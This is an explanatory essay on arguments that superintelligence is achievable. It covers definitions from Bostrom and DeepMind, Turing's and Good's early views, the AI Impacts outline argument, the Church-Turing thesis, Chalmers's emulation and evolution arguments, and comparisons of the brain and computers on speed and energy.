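# Arguments that superintelligence is achievable

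## What does it mean to say that superintelligence is achievable?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human performance in almost all cognitive fields, from mathematics and engineering to social skill. No existing system meets that description. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether any machine could, and the argument has recently become more practical. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. People who disagree about what comes after human-level AI often mean different things by "superintelligence" and by "achievable".

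### The terms

A narrow AI performs one kind of task, such as playing Go or sorting grain. It is not superintelligent, even if it performs that task far better than any person can. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues take "typical" to mean the median human. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are, though they lack generality. The comparison with a typical person is imprecise. In their survey of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" and asked about machines that could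 do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert still objected, writing that they could not say what a typical human is.

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in 1997, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His 2014 wording, which Müller and Bostrom quote, requires an intellect to go far beyond human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Both versions define superintelligence by performance alone. In the 1997 paper, Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and that it might or might not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not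 intellects and do much worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind set a much higher standard. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must work perhaps ten times faster than they do. With twenty thousand experts, that means outdoing 200,000 years of expert labour in about one year, and doing the same on virtually every other kind of task. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with unlimited tools could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. The standard is less extreme than it looks, since a single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Still, a machine somewhat smarter than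 the smartest person in every subject could meet Bostrom's definition but not DeepMind's.

Genewein and colleagues assume that these labels lie on a continuous scale, the universal intelligence measure, which two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised in earlier work. A system's score is its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks given more weight. Nobody can work out the exact score of a real system, and Genewein and colleagues do not use the measure literally. They use it to treat AGI and superintelligence as regions of one scale with no sharp border between them. The highest possible score belongs to universal AI, an agent that no computer can run and that real machines could only approach. A superintelligence would score lower than universal AI and would be, in the report's words, "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since the limits of physics and computation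 would still apply to it.

Since September 2026, the US administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence" under the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### Turing, Good and Bostrom

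The modern debate starts with the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether some imaginable digital computer could do well at this game, not whether the computers of his day could. He believed that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes.

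Turing's paper answers nine objections to the idea that machines can think. One is theological, that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and another rests on telepathy, for which Turing believed the statistical evidence was overwhelming. Some people told him that a machine would never be kind, learn from experience or do anything really new. Turing suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, had very little storage and each served one limited purpose. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed but never completed, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time. He proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, and he expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. The objection from mathematical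 logic, that for any given machine there are questions it cannot answer correctly, has outlasted most of the others.

Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". His paper removes reasons for thinking the project hopeless but doesn't show that it would succeed. The paper was also about machines matching people, and he hoped they would eventually compete with us "in all purely intellectual fields". By 1951 he had gone further. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes him that year as thinking it probable that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a warning from the same year that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do.

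In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined this further idea as an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He added that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Good (1962) had earlier imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that engineers could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more.

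In a 1997 paper, Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power at up to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, multiplying its 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, a hundred signals a second and five bits a signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier estimated 10¹⁴, based on the human retina. Bostrom took Moore's law to mean that processor speed doubles every twelve to eighteen months, and calculated that the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and his own between 2015 and 2024. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had already passed Moravec's figure.

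His guesses about software fared worse. He expected neuroscientists to understand how the brain learns well enough by about 2012 for engineers to copy its methods, and in 2008 he saw no major breakthrough yet in general AI. He also thought that backpropagation, a standard method for training artificial neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Today's general-purpose models, such as large language models, are far larger networks trained with it.

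### Four separate claims

"Superintelligence is achievable" can mean any of the following:

- No law of physics forbids a superintelligence (physical possibility).
- People could build one with knowledge and resources they could obtain (feasibility).
- Someone probably will build one.
- Someone will build one soon.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the ones above it and depends on them. Anybody who expects superintelligence within five years must also accept that people can build it and that physics permits it, but it is possible to find the five-year forecast absurd and still accept every other claim on the list.

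Something can be physically possible but not feasible. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), an outline argument by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of recreating the last ten minutes of Niagara Falls with every drop exactly where it was. Physics allows that arrangement of water, because it has just occurred, but people may never be able to produce it again on purpose. They would have to specify where all the water was. Even with a fairly detailed specification, small errors at the start would grow until the new waterfall looked nothing like the old one. AI Impacts sees neither difficulty in building superhuman minds, presumably because the builder only needs something that performs well and doesn't have to copy an exact original.

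Whether people would choose to build superintelligence is a separate question from whether they could. Bostrom argued with some confidence in 1997 that they would, because of the economic and military motives. He acknowledged that strong political forces might oppose the work once machines approached the human level, but he doubted that a ban would hold.

Bostrom observed that by studying what is physically feasible, we can at best learn what will happen if people want it to happen, not when. In his abstract he announced a case for believing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. In 2008 he added that one could also make a case against this, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. Good had been bolder, thinking it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.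 His forecast was wrong, but that does not show that such a machine is physically impossible. A long run of missed dates does suggest that the work is harder than its advocates suppose, as Bostrom conceded about the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s. He blamed the hardware, which had about the computing power of an insect, and argued that failure under those conditions could not show that AI would remain unfeasible for ever.

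### The argument in ten steps

AI Impacts sets out the whole case for superhuman AI in a form short enough to inspect. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

1. Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. We know of no reason to expect that brains are near the limits of possible intelligence.
3. Artificial minds appear to have some built-in advantages over human ones, such as speed, size and ease of copying.
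4. So superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. If such minds are physically possible, that strongly suggests that people could feasibly create them.
6. Present AI systems already have abilities similar in kind to human ones, which suggests that modified versions of the same methods could match people.
7. So superhuman AI is very likely to be feasible (from 4, 5 and 6).
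8. Superhuman AI would be very valuable, because it could do most human work better or more cheaply.
9. So there will be large incentives to create it (from 8).
10. So someone will probably create it (from 7 and 9).

The list moves from physical possibility (1 to 4) to feasibility (5 to 7) and then to the forecast that someone will build superintelligence (8 to 10). It includes no date, and AI Impacts says only "at some point".

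Nobody doubts that brains exist, so much of the argument depends on the claim that they are not near the limit of possible intelligence. Without that claim, the argument might show only that machines can equal people. AI Impacts supports it by noting that there is no known reason to think otherwise, and by giving examples. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine could play it faster or more cheaply but not better. In Go, there was plenty of room to improve on human play. AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful accounting of how much room for improvement there is across tasks in general.

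The argument depends at least as much on the step from possible to feasible. People already create human brains by having children, but AI Impacts grants that this does not straightforwardly show that they could create any other system as intelligent. It relies mainly on the claim that no difficulties like the waterfall's stand in the way, and it treats the resemblance between present systems and human minds as separate, weaker support. Possibility and feasibility are easy to confuse, even in a careful outline. When AI Impacts first posted the argument, on 6 August 2022, the heading over steps 1 to 7 described superhuman AI as "physically possible", but the same heading on the group's wiki says "physically feasible".

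Another step in the argument goes from a machine's value to an incentive to build it. A machine could be worth a great deal to the world without repaying the people who build it. AI Impacts expects the creators to capture a substantial part of the value, as sellers of other commercial software do, but notes that social or legal consequences could remove the incentive. It calls this step "relatively uncertain" and doesn't apply that label to any other step.

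The conclusion also falls short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, let alone DeepMind's. AI Impacts uses "superhuman AI" to mean a set of AI systems that together perform at the human level on virtually all tasks and substantially above it on some. Programs that together matched people at nearly everything and far outdid them at chess and arithmetic would qualify. To show that superintelligence is achievable, the argument also needs the premise that machines able to match people on virtually all tasks could come to exceed them by a wide margin in nearly every field.

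## Do human brains show that a machine could think as well as a person?

AI Impacts begins its case for superhuman AI with the human brain. People are physical systems, and they have general intelligence, since one person can learn to cook, keep accounts and prove theorems. So the laws of physics permit a physical system with general intelligence. Nobody needs to know how the brain works to accept this. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote Moravec's comparison with flight, which is that birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it.

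A single human brain does not prove that a machine could reach human level, if "human level" means matching any chosen person at any task. As AI Impacts points out, no single brain meets that standard. The best surgeon is not also the best translator. Perhaps each brain has room for the knowledge of only one career, in which case a machine that could do every job would have to store far more than a brain does and might cost far more to run than a person. The human population as a whole does prove that this level is possible, because it can do any task as well as its most proficient member. AI Impacts counts the cost of a task as the labour of the person who does it, not the upkeep of everyone else.

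This matters little for AGI, which only has to match a typical person, and typical people already exist. It matters more for a single affordable machine with every expert's skills, because nothing like that has ever existed.

### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

Someone could accept all of this and still believe that only living tissue can think. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) list the possibility of non-biological intelligence among three questions that divide those who expect AI to transform society from those who doubt it. They regard the disagreement as more philosophical than technical. To apply to computers, the argument also needs the premise that a computer can compute whatever in the brain makes people intelligent.

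People often defend that premise by citing the Church-Turing thesis. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose table is on its tape. An ordinary computer could do the same if its memory never ran out. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent definition of computation. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method, meaning a finite list of exact instructions, such as those for long multiplication, that a person could follow to the end with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. The evidence for the thesis is strong. Logicians have tried to define "effective method" precisely in many ways, and every attempt has picked out the same set of functions.

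The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote, as human "computers" did for a living in 1936, not what brains or other physical objects can do. Some functions are beyond every Turing machine. For example, none can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If the brain's workings depended on a function like that, no Turing machine could simulate the brain exactly, and the thesis would still be true. Whether a completed neuroscience will need such functions is an open question, according to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) concludes that the thesis does not support the view that computation explains our mental capacities, which he treats as an empirical hypothesis.

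### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) that a universal computer can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". By this he meant that some program would make the computer indistinguishable from the system in any experiment on its inputs and outputs. The computer must also work by finite means, so that only a finite part of it moves at each step, under a rule that someone could write down in full. If this Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true, it applies to brains, since they are finite physical systems.

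In this strict form, the principle is false of Turing machines in classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than there are whole numbers, while a Turing machine has only as many possible finite inputs as there are whole numbers. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. This computer would not compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, give a looser version, close to one Stephen Wolfram proposed in 1985: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The looser version is enough for the argument from the brain, because a person's own behavior varies from day to day, so a simulation doesn't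 have to be perfect to be as clever as the original.

Both versions are conjectures. Deutsch compared his principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute. Similarly, no experiment could refute his principle by showing that some system can't be simulated, because it would have to rule out infinitely many programs. But physicists would have to give up the principle if a well-tested physical theory contradicted it.

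Theorists have described several ways in which the claim that a Turing machine could simulate any physical process might fail. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a familiar equation can start in a computable state and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can reproduce, though nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. István Németi and colleagues imagined an observer who approaches a rotating black hole while a computer on Earth runs for ever. Gravity slows the observer's clock so much that the endless calculation fits into a finite stretch of the observer's time. Copeland and Shagrir find "not a shred of evidence" that even the strongest physical version of the claim is false in the actual universe, but they think calling it true would be very premature. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey (2014) go too far in *what is superintelligence?*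 when they describe the idea that a Turing machine could simulate whatever goes on in any volume of space as a well-accepted theory.

A computer might be able to simulate a physical system even if no algorithm can answer every question about it. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible arrangement of interacting quantum particles, whether the material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. As Copeland and Shagrir explain, a computer might still simulate each of these materials to any desired accuracy. Similarly, every step of a Turing machine is computable, even though no program can always tell whether the machine will stop. To build an artificial mind, a computer would need to do what a brain does over a finite time, which doesn't require answering every question about what the brain would do if it ran forever.

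The argument also needs much less than the whole principle. It only needs brains to be computable, which could be true even if the principle fails near black holes. A more practical difficulty is that the principle doesn't limit how much computing power a simulation can use. A simulation might need a computer the size of a planet and still satisfy the principle.

### What neural networks can approximate

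The universal approximation theorem concerns artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's general-purpose models. George Cybenko proved one version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another in the same year. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a network with a single layer of N hidden units,

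g(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

whose output g(x) is within ε of f(x) for every input x in the range. Here σ is a fixed curve, such as an S-shape, and the v, w and b are numbers that training adjusts. If some human skill amounts to a continuous function, for instance from the pixels of a scan to the probability of a tumour, then some network can match it as closely as anyone wants.

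The theorem guarantees only that the network exists. N may be astronomically large. Training may never find the right numbers, and the available examples may not be enough to identify them. The network may also give badly wrong outputs for inputs outside the range. A person's reply to a question depends on years of earlier experience, so treating a whole mind as one function would require including all that experience in the input.

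The universal approximation theorem shows that simple units can together compute complicated functions, but it doesn't bring a thinking machine much closer. Polynomials can also approximate continuous functions, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, and nobody took his proof as a sign that thinking machines were near.

### The argument from emulating a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument from the brain into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least at the level of an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. His first argument is:

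1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try.

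Chalmers supports the first premise by appealing to biology. Every organ seems to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts follow laws, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. He supports the second partly with the claim that we can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, which relies on something like the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, and partly with the steady progress in understanding and simulating living things. The third is nearly true by definition, because he judges intelligence by behaviour.

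Several well-known critics of AI deny that a computer could do what the brain does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people surpass any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but his main reply is that his argument doesn't need the artificial system to be a conventional computer, or a computer at all. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, so if its intelligence depends on unusual quantum processes, engineers could build a device that uses them. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism that works below the level of symbols, and engineers could copy that too. The reply works, but if Penrose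 were right, more and faster computers of the present kind would not be enough to produce an artificial mind.

Chalmers gives more weight to the possibility that something non-physical acts on the brain, which would mean the brain isn't a mechanism. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical changes what the brain does in a way that nobody could emulate. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

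In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered twenty-six commentaries on the paper. Three commentators feared that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. He replied that engineers could give the machine a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computing power. Another commentator, Igor Aleksander, argued that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design a better one. Chalmers answered that people could first copy a brain by brute force, then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy.

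He gave a rough timetable in reply to Arkady Plotnitsky's worry that the brain may be too complex to emulate. He expected simulations of individual cells and their connections to be very good by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside the brain and a third century for the body and its environment, and called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

The second premise is the weakest. We can't infer how hard it will be to measure and copy a brain from the fact that it is a mechanism, and three centuries is a guess. Even a perfect emulation would only match the original brain, so Chalmers needs a separate argument, about methods that people can keep improving, to show that machines could surpass the human level.

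### Performance, consciousness and the Chinese room

The best-known objection to the third premise comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rulebook prescribes and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, since the person runs the program without understanding any Chinese.

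The standard answer, called the systems reply, is that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, and the person is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Searle objected that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work mentally, and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the person's head would then contain two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

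The argument from the brain doesn't depend on whether Searle is right about the Chinese room. He stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and denied only that producing them amounts to understanding. He also accepted that computers could simulate brains. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes him in 1992 answering that question "demonstrably 'Yes'". He supported this answer poorly, by relying on the Church-Turing thesis, which is about human calculation rather than brains. But he didn't dispute that a machine could do what a brain does.

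Chalmers sets this kind of objection aside by defining intelligence, for his purposes, in terms of a system's outputs. He argues that machines producing apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. For example, a proof of a famous conjecture would still be a proof if the machine that found it felt nothing.

Whether machines could be conscious is a separate question, because a machine without subjective experience could still match people at every task. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, how likely it is that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer was 90 per cent, though the sample probably included too many people who already thought such minds likely or important.

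### The argument from evolution

The second of the arguments in Chalmers's 2010 paper starts from the history of the brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution has no foresight and needed no intelligence to begin with. If it could produce human minds, people ought to be able to produce comparable minds much faster by using their own intelligence. The first premise of this argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, and the second is that if evolution did so, people can too. Chalmers suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both. Anyone who thinks that evolution needed divine help or enormous luck will then reject the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept.

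Evolution may have produced human intelligence by luck, and this is harder to rule out than it seems. Every civilisation finds itself on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't directly infer how hard it was from the fact that it evolved here. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to suppose that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level minds. The inhabitants of that planet would look back and see that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on most planets with life.

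How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. One rule, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe contains far more observers, so under this rule our existence is evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find this objectionable because the rule supports that conclusion with almost no biological evidence.

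People who reject the rule have to look at the biological record instead, including cases in which similar abilities evolved more than once. Octopuses, for example, evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors. Unlike our own intelligence, theirs isn't guaranteed by the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom find that such evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which intelligence might be exceedingly hard to evolve. They conclude that the evolutionary argument should still make us somewhat more confident that people can build human-level AI.

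Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even another century of Moore's law would not make computers fast enough to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. They put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10²⁴, and allowed 10²⁵ for all animals together. Simulating that many neurons over the whole period would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron was. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶.

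Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, and greater intelligence often uses more energy than it helps an animal gain. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would cut the computing power required by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

Chalmers's argument doesn't require engineers to repeat evolution. But if they use other methods, the second premise depends on how good they are at finding shortcuts, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence of that ability has to come from somewhere other than evolution. In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers accepted that the worries about luck and complexity were serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the one from emulation.

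### Is intelligence like a waterfall or a hash function?

Besides the exact repeat of Niagara Falls, AI Impacts gives the input to a hash function as an example of something that can exist but that people may never manage to produce. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of characters. Computing the string is easy, but if the function is a good one, recovering the data from the string is practically impossible. If you have only the string, you know that some input produced it, but you may never find that input, even though you could write it down in seconds if you knew what it was.

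Intelligence depends much less on exact details than the waterfall does. Billions of people have it, no two of their brains are wired alike, and children become intelligent despite endless small accidents as their brains grow. So an engineer has a very large number of acceptable targets. Brain emulation is the route most like the waterfall, because it requires measuring one particular brain in great detail, but even then the copy only has to behave roughly as a person would.

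The comparison with the hash function is harder to dismiss. Someone searching for the input gets no help from near misses, because an almost correct input gives a string no closer to the right one than a random guess does. If intelligence were like that, working designs would exist, but no series of small improvements would lead to them. This is much the same as Shulman and Bostrom's case in which intelligence evolves on almost no planets. The gradual evolution of larger and cleverer brains is weaker evidence against this possibility than it seems, because if that was the only way to produce us, our planet would have such a history however rare it was elsewhere.

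Artificial systems give evidence that doesn't have this problem, since our existence doesn't depend on whether AI research succeeds. AI Impacts observes that present methods already produce systems that recognise images and write human-like language at some level of performance. It says it would be somewhat surprising if reaching the human level at these tasks took completely different methods. Such partial success, which a search for a hash function's input never gives, is good evidence that the abilities machines already have in part can be improved gradually. It is weaker evidence about abilities machines haven't yet shown at all.

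## Is there room above the human level?

The case for superintelligence depends on human brains falling well short of the best possible thinker. AI Impacts mainly argues that there is no known reason to doubt this, but the brain's history and materials also give some reasons to believe it.

### What held the brain back

Evolution shaped the brain under constraints that engineers don't face. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI, points out that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Computers have no such limit and can be the size of a warehouse. Brains also need a lot of energy. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high-frequency firing*, a study of the mouse optic nerve, notes that the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy. For most of our history, people with bigger brains would have had to find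 more food.

Bigger brains also need longer fibres to connect their extra neurons, so the brain's volume grows faster than the number of neurons, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. Signals take longer to travel along these fibres. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* finds longer delays in larger animals, and suggests that this may be why large brains divide their work among specialised regions. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) describes how the folding of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, makes brains smaller and faster than they would otherwise be.

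Evolution did well with the materials it had, but it could build only with living cells, not with materials such as copper wire. It also could not scrap a design and start again, because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. AISafety.info describes people as just the first generally intelligent system that worked. It would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to build a civilisation also had the best possible brain for building one.

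### Neurons and chips

By the usual estimates, a neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while a two-gigahertz processor completes two billion cycles, about ten million times as many. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. Signals in a computer can travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, which is 300 million metres a second, making them up to 2.5 million times as fast.

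These ratios don't mean that a computer thinks millions of times faster than a person. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and a chip might need many cycles to imitate that. The brain's neurons also work at the same time, so the brain gets a lot done with slow parts. AISafety.info notes that a computer would need a million times the brain's computing power to do the brain's work in a millionth of the time.

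Chips also use a lot of energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, which is roughly 64,000 times as much.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares transistors with neurons more cautiously. It assumes that a neuron fires 100 times a second and that imitating one firing takes a thousand transistor operations, done one after another. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then imitate a million firings a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. At that speed, a machine would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

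The thousand is a guess, and it covers only the signal, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. The authors say that scientists don't agree on how many transistors that computation would take, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in a row. The calculation is good evidence that physics allows thinking much faster than ours. It doesn't help anyone find the right program to run, and speed alone doesn't make thinking better, since a dog that thought 10,000 times faster still couldn't do algebra.

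### Copying, sharing and memory

Machines could also surpass people in ways that have little to do with speed. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve.

The ability to be copied is probably the most important advantage AI systems have over humans. A surgeon takes more than a decade to train, and the skill is lost when the surgeon dies. An AI system is a set of files, so its owner can copy it with everything it has learned, run thousands of copies at once, pause them, restore them from a backup, or move them to a better computer.

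Copies of an AI system can pool what they learn. If they share the same internal structure, each can work out how its experience should change its weights, and all of them can apply the average of those changes. People have to describe or demonstrate what they know, and much of it gets lost. Machines can also have far larger memories than people. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds, and that AI systems have already shown they can memorise large parts of the internet.

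Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. A thousand identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they may be less useful than a thousand different experts on a problem that one copy can't solve. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's actions is not always enough to learn how to act. They also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can take in and give out so little information. On this view, machines may never form such models because they don't have the same limit. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give machines some ability to reason with human abstractions, but they leave open whether that ability is enough.

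### What physics allows on 20 watts

In 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that anyone can use to erase one bit of information:

E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. Body temperature is 310 kelvin, so the minimum in a human body is

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. If it spent all of that on erasing bits at the minimum price, it could erase

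20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts to estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections between neurons. Carlsmith thinks a neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which would mean that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross those connections every second. At 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, matching the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10 per cent.

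Bit erasures and arithmetic operations are different units, so Landauer's limit doesn't show that physics would allow nearly seven million times as much computing as the brain does on the same power. An operation on ordinary computer hardware erases many bits. Carlsmith calculates that even at Landauer's limit, current multiplier designs could perform only about 10¹⁹ operations a second on 20 watts.

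That figure isn't a strict ceiling either, because a computation that loses no information requires no minimum amount of energy. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) gives the example of swapping two bits, which erases no information because a second swap restores the original arrangement.

Researchers disagree about how efficient the brain already is. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's energy use for computing and communication at only 1.26 times Landauer's limit. It assumes that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and that each involves 128 bits, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, compared with the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for this work. With Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same calculation would put the brain at nearly 8,000 times the limit. The figure of 128 bits is also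 doubtful, because it treats neurons as if they did arithmetic like a digital computer. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) calculates that each time a neuron fires, it uses enough energy to erase nearly eight billion bits at the limit.

Jake Cannell makes a more careful case that the brain is efficient in *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could keep improving by about that factor after machines matched the brain, but if the brain were already close to the limit, little improvement would remain. Cannell argues that reliable switches, analogue signals and wiring all need much more energy than Landauer's minimum.

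*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that physics doesn't require this much energy. A machine can recover part of the energy that represents a bit, and there is no minimum energy for moving a bit. Cannell estimated that the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, while the reply puts the physical minimum below 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, not reversible ones that avoid erasing information.

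With that qualification, Cannell's argument is about engineering. It may be relevant to how fast hardware could improve in the next few decades, but it doesn't show that the brain is near the limits of physics. And a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts, as the brain does. A 20-megawatt data centre uses as much power as a million brains, so it could do a million brains' worth of computing even if its chips were only as efficient as neurons.

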